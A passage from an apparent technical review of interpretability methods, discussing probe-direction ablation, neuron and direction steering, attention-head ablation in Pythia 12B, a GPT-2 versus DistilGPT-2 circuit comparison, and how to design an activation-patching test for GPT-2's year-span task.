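According to the main text, removing a single direction lowered performance on the parity and permutation tasks by at most 4.9%. An appendix gives much larger single-direction losses for parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Removing directions repeatedly lowered performance by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, so the small losses from removing one direction were misleading.

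The large losses are less surprising than they look, though. In the parity and permutation tasks, the probe's target is the model's own answer, and the layer tested was usually the last, after which little computation remains except reading off the answer. The bracket result for 32 directions is more informative because it comes from the transformer's first layer. So would be a test on GPT-2's head 7.10, since several later MLPs still have to compute an end year from the start year.

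In one Mamba model, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe almost to chance on parity but didn't lower the model's accuracy. The model may have used information that the linear probes couldn't read. The method was also less reliable in larger pretrained models with 130 to 160 million parameters. On parity, these models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance, compared with about 2% and 1% when random directions were removed. But the probe reached chance within the limit of 256 directions in only 4 of the 16 tests on these models.

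For a regression that predicts one number, it is possible to do better with a single direction. Let $c$ be the list of covariances between each entry of the head's output and the start year, and let $\hat{c}$ be the same list scaled to length 1. We remove this direction instead of the probe's weights:

$$h' = h - (\hat{c} \cdot h)\,\hat{c}$$

Any new linear probe computes a weighted sum $u \cdot h'$. Its covariance with the year is

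$$u \cdot \left(c - (\hat{c} \cdot c)\,\hat{c}\right) = 0$$

so on these prompts, no linear regression can do better than guessing the average. In the $(y, y)$ example, $c$ points equally along both numbers, and removing it leaves $(0, 0)$. This is close to the mean projection that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used for labels.

Some information about the year can remain after this removal. If the start years lie along a half circle, the removal takes away the coordinate that runs from early to late years. The other coordinate shows how far a year is from the middle of the range, so it still separates 50 from 10 and 90. The new probes should therefore include a small nonlinear one and be tested on start years absent from their training data.

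Standardising the activations before fitting the probe is usually good practice, but it creates another problem. Applying the probe to the original activations requires dividing each weight by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation entry, so entries that barely vary can dominate the probe's direction. In one pretrained Mamba model, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Removing that direction reduced the model's performance by 0.02%, but this doesn't show whether the model needed the information. *Refit the Probe* interprets single-direction results only if the activations vary at least three times as much along the probe's direction as along a random one.

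### Steering publication and birth years

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons in Llama-2 whose weights were similar to the direction of their time probe. One of them, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of the 7B model, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next digit would indicate the decade. They then held the neuron at a fixed value on every token of the prompt and repeated this for a range of values. Changing only this neuron changed the model's top prediction for all three works they show (a song, a film and a book).

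The result shows that the neuron can influence the predicted decade, but not that the model normally relies on it, because a fixed value on every token may be unlike anything that occurs in ordinary text. The comparison is also fairly weak. The nine other neurons, which Gurnee and Tegmark call random, are numbers 0 to 8 in the same layer. Neurons that vary as much as the tested neuron and have equally large output weights would be a fairer comparison.

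Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found directions for numeric properties such as a person's birth year and steered the model by shifting its activations along them, instead of changing single neurons. As the shift grew, the model gave later and later birth years for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902. This is much better evidence than a single changed answer, since random damage is unlikely to produce a series of years in the right order. As with the time neuron, steering can show only that the direction can change the answer, and ablation is needed to test whether the model needs that direction.

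### Removing heads from Pythia 12B

The clearest loss of a year-related ability comes from a study that didn't use a probe. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) identified heads from their weights alone. They calculated which tokens each head would promote given the embedding of a particular token. For "year to following year", a head succeeded on 1943 if 1944 was among the ten tokens it promoted most. Its score was the fraction of many such pairs on which it succeeded.

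Setting the outputs of the highest-scoring heads in Pythia 12B to zero reduced the model's accuracy at giving the following year from 0.92 to 0.00. Accuracy on comparison tasks, such as naming a country's capital, fell only from 0.83 to 0.79. Removing equally many random heads instead left accuracy on the year task at 0.87.

So the model needs these heads to name the following year, but the size of the effect is partly due to the procedure. Elhelo and Geva removed more and more heads, up to 150 of the model's 1,440, and stopped when accuracy reached zero. They also chose comparison tasks that shared few heads with the year task, which made a small loss on those tasks more likely.

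The experiment doesn't show how the heads represent the year. A head could map 1943 to 1944 and 1944 to 1945 as separate associations, without placing the years on a line. Setting a head to zero also removes everything else it contributes. But by removing many heads at once, Elhelo and Geva avoided the problem in the example with heads A and B, where removing either one alone had no effect.

### The same circuit in a smaller model?

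In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a model trained to imitate it with six layers, half as many. On the year-span task, DistilGPT-2 gave valid end years a total probability of 0.750, which is 87.7% of GPT-2 small's 0.855.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that training moved the function of GPT-2's head 9.1 to head 4.1 in the smaller model. The two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945, and the largest direct contributions to the answer also moved from layer 9 to layer 4. But similar attention patterns mean only that the heads read from similar positions, and they could still write different information.

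Another possible and simpler explanation for the similarity is that DistilGPT-2 inherited this head from GPT-2 and retained it through training. DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2, and both heads are number 1 in their layers, so the head was inherited if layer 4 started as a copy of layer 9.

The study patched two earlier heads, 0.1 and 1.5, by running the models on prompts with altered years and restoring each head's original output. This recovered 52% and 47% of the lost probability in DistilGPT-2, and 61% and 56% in GPT-2. The GPT-2 figures add up to more than 100%, so the two heads can't be making separate, additive contributions.

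Hanna and colleagues' full circuit includes head 0.1 but not 1.5. The circuit's heads 5.1 and 5.5 would also have been worth testing, because DistilGPT-2 has a layer 5. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they haven't verified the whole circuit. Patching head 4.1 with its output for another start year would test their main claim directly.

### Replacing 1732 with 1760

The same kind of patch can test whether GPT-2 uses the year in head 7.10's output. The researcher runs the model on the year-span prompt with 1732, but replaces the head's output at the last position with its output from the same prompt with 1760.

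The probability difference is the wrong score for this test. If the cutoff moves from 32 to 60, the model predicts years after 60, and these are valid end years for 1732 too. The score could therefore stay high even if the patch worked perfectly. A better measure is $M$, the total probability of the years from 33 to 60, which are valid after 1732 but not after 1760. The effect of the patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{M_{1732} - M_{\text{patched}}}{M_{1732} - M_{1760}}$$

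An effect of 0 means that patching did not change $M$, and an effect of 1 means that the model gives these years as little probability as it does for the 1760 prompt. In an invented example, $M$ is 0.75 for the 1732 prompt and 0.05 for the 1760 prompt. If patching head 7.10 lowers $M$ to 0.61, the effect is 0.14/0.70 = 0.20. If patching all seven heads lowers it to 0.12, the effect is 0.63/0.70 = 0.90. A small effect for one head and a large one for the group would fit the circuit well.

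The researcher should also plot the whole distribution, because $M$ would fall even if the patch merely spread the probability over all years. Repeating the patch with other pairs of years, in both directions, would show whether the cutoff follows the patched-in year. For comparison, the researcher can patch head 7.8 in the same way, or replace head 7.10's output with its output from a prompt about a dynasty that began in 1532. That prompt has a different noun and century but the same two-digit start year, so the cutoff should stay at 32.

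The researcher can also test the probe's direction by patching only the part of the output that lies along it. In the earlier example of a head that writes the year and a marker, patching the whole output would change the model's score, but patching only the year would not, because the model does not use the part that the probe found.

A patch along one direction can also change the answer when the model doesn't use the year from the patched head. *Refit the Probe* cites Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), who found that such patches can act through a normally inactive pathway. Suppose a head writes the year and a second number that is always 0, and the later layers read only the second number. A probe with equal weights on both still reads the year correctly. The difference between 1732 and 1760 is (28, 0), and its component along the probe's direction is (14, 14). The patch therefore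 changes the second number from 0 to 14, which alters the answer even though the model never uses the year from this head. Patching the head's whole output avoids this problem because it uses only vectors that the head actually produces.

| Result | Claim that GPT-2 uses the year in head 7.10 |
|---|---|
| The cutoff moves towards the patched-in year for many pairs, but not in the comparisons | Supported |
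| The whole output moves the cutoff, but its part along the probe's direction doesn't | Supported for the head, weakened for the probe's direction |
| Only the part along the probe's direction moves the cutoff | Open, because the patch may act through a normally inactive pathway |
| The cutoff blurs but doesn't follow the patched-in year | Open, because the patch may only have caused damage |
| Output from another prompt with the same start year moves the cutoff just as much | Weakened, because the effect may come from the noun or century |
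| Head 7.10 has no effect alone, but all seven heads together move the cutoff | Open, because the other heads may carry the same year |
| Head 7.10 still has no effect when the other six heads carry the start year 01 | Weakened |

In the last of these tests, the researcher fixes the other six heads at their outputs from the 1701 prompt and switches head 7.10 between its outputs for 1732 and 1760. In the example with heads A and B, this would reveal head A's contribution, because head B could no longer keep the cutoff at 32.
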